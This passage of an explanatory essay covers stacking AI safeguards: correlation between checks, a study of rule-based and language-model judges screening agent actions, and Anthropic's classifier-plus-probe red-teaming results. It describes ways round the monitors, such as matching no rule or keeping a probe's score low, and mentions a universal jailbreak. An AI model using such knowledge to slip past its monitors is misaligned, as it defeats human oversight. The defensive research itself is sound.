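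Luo and Han chose the attacks in CASCADE for their success on undefended models and didn't adapt them to the stacks. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks designed to beat particular defenses. A 97% cut is therefore weak evidence about how well a stack would hold against an attacker who studies it first.

### When is another layer worth adding?

Correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the second safeguard still cuts the share of successful attacks by about a third, from 20% to 13.6%. *STACK* (2025) reports that attackers can defeat safeguard pipelines stage by stage, but that the pipelines still gave partial protection.

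The benefit depends on finding a safeguard that catches what the others miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. These are the results on 560 actions that the systems should have blocked:

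| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two language models. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, because a judge from DeepSeek tended to miss the same actions as judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

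Yang also measured how many missed actions each new layer caught when added to a group of three judges. A request for human review counted as a miss, because counting it as a catch would blur the comparison. The four possible groups of three judges missed between 19 and 32 actions. Adding the rules caught 17 to 28 of these, while adding the fourth judge caught at most 13. Yang then added more rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed. The new rules resemble attack B in the earlier ten-behavior example, which succeeded only where attack A already had.

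However, independence alone isn't enough. On a separate set of actions, mostly involving cloud services and other infrastructure, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. Yang also didn't test against an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

A fair test of a new layer should also account for false refusals. A developer can make a single safeguard stricter instead of adding another, so a stack should be compared with a single safeguard that refuses as many harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Anthropic by setting each system to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, then testing it on about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts.

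Combining a probe of the target's activations with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. The probe adds almost no computation because the target has already computed the activations. The test used saved attacks, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold against an attacker who optimized against both the probe and the classifier.

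Cunningham and colleagues then had people attack a complete system built from these parts. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attack got detailed answers to all eight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, so a layered defense doesn't have to refuse as much as Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack did.

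Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's previous system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about 3.7 in the 198,000 attempts on the new system, and finding one or none would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The new system uses much less compute and is probably at least as strong, but the red-teaming doesn't firmly establish that it is harder to break.

The probe monitors all conversations and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the separate classifier. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive, since flagging a conversation only triggers another check. But an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough never faces the classifier, so the whole system can catch only the attacks that the probe notices. An earlier two-stage version used a small classifier in place of the probe, and no one in the paid red-teaming program got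 detailed answers to all eight questions from that version either. Expert red-teamers outside the program later broke it with a universal jailbreak, using automated tools and considerable effort.
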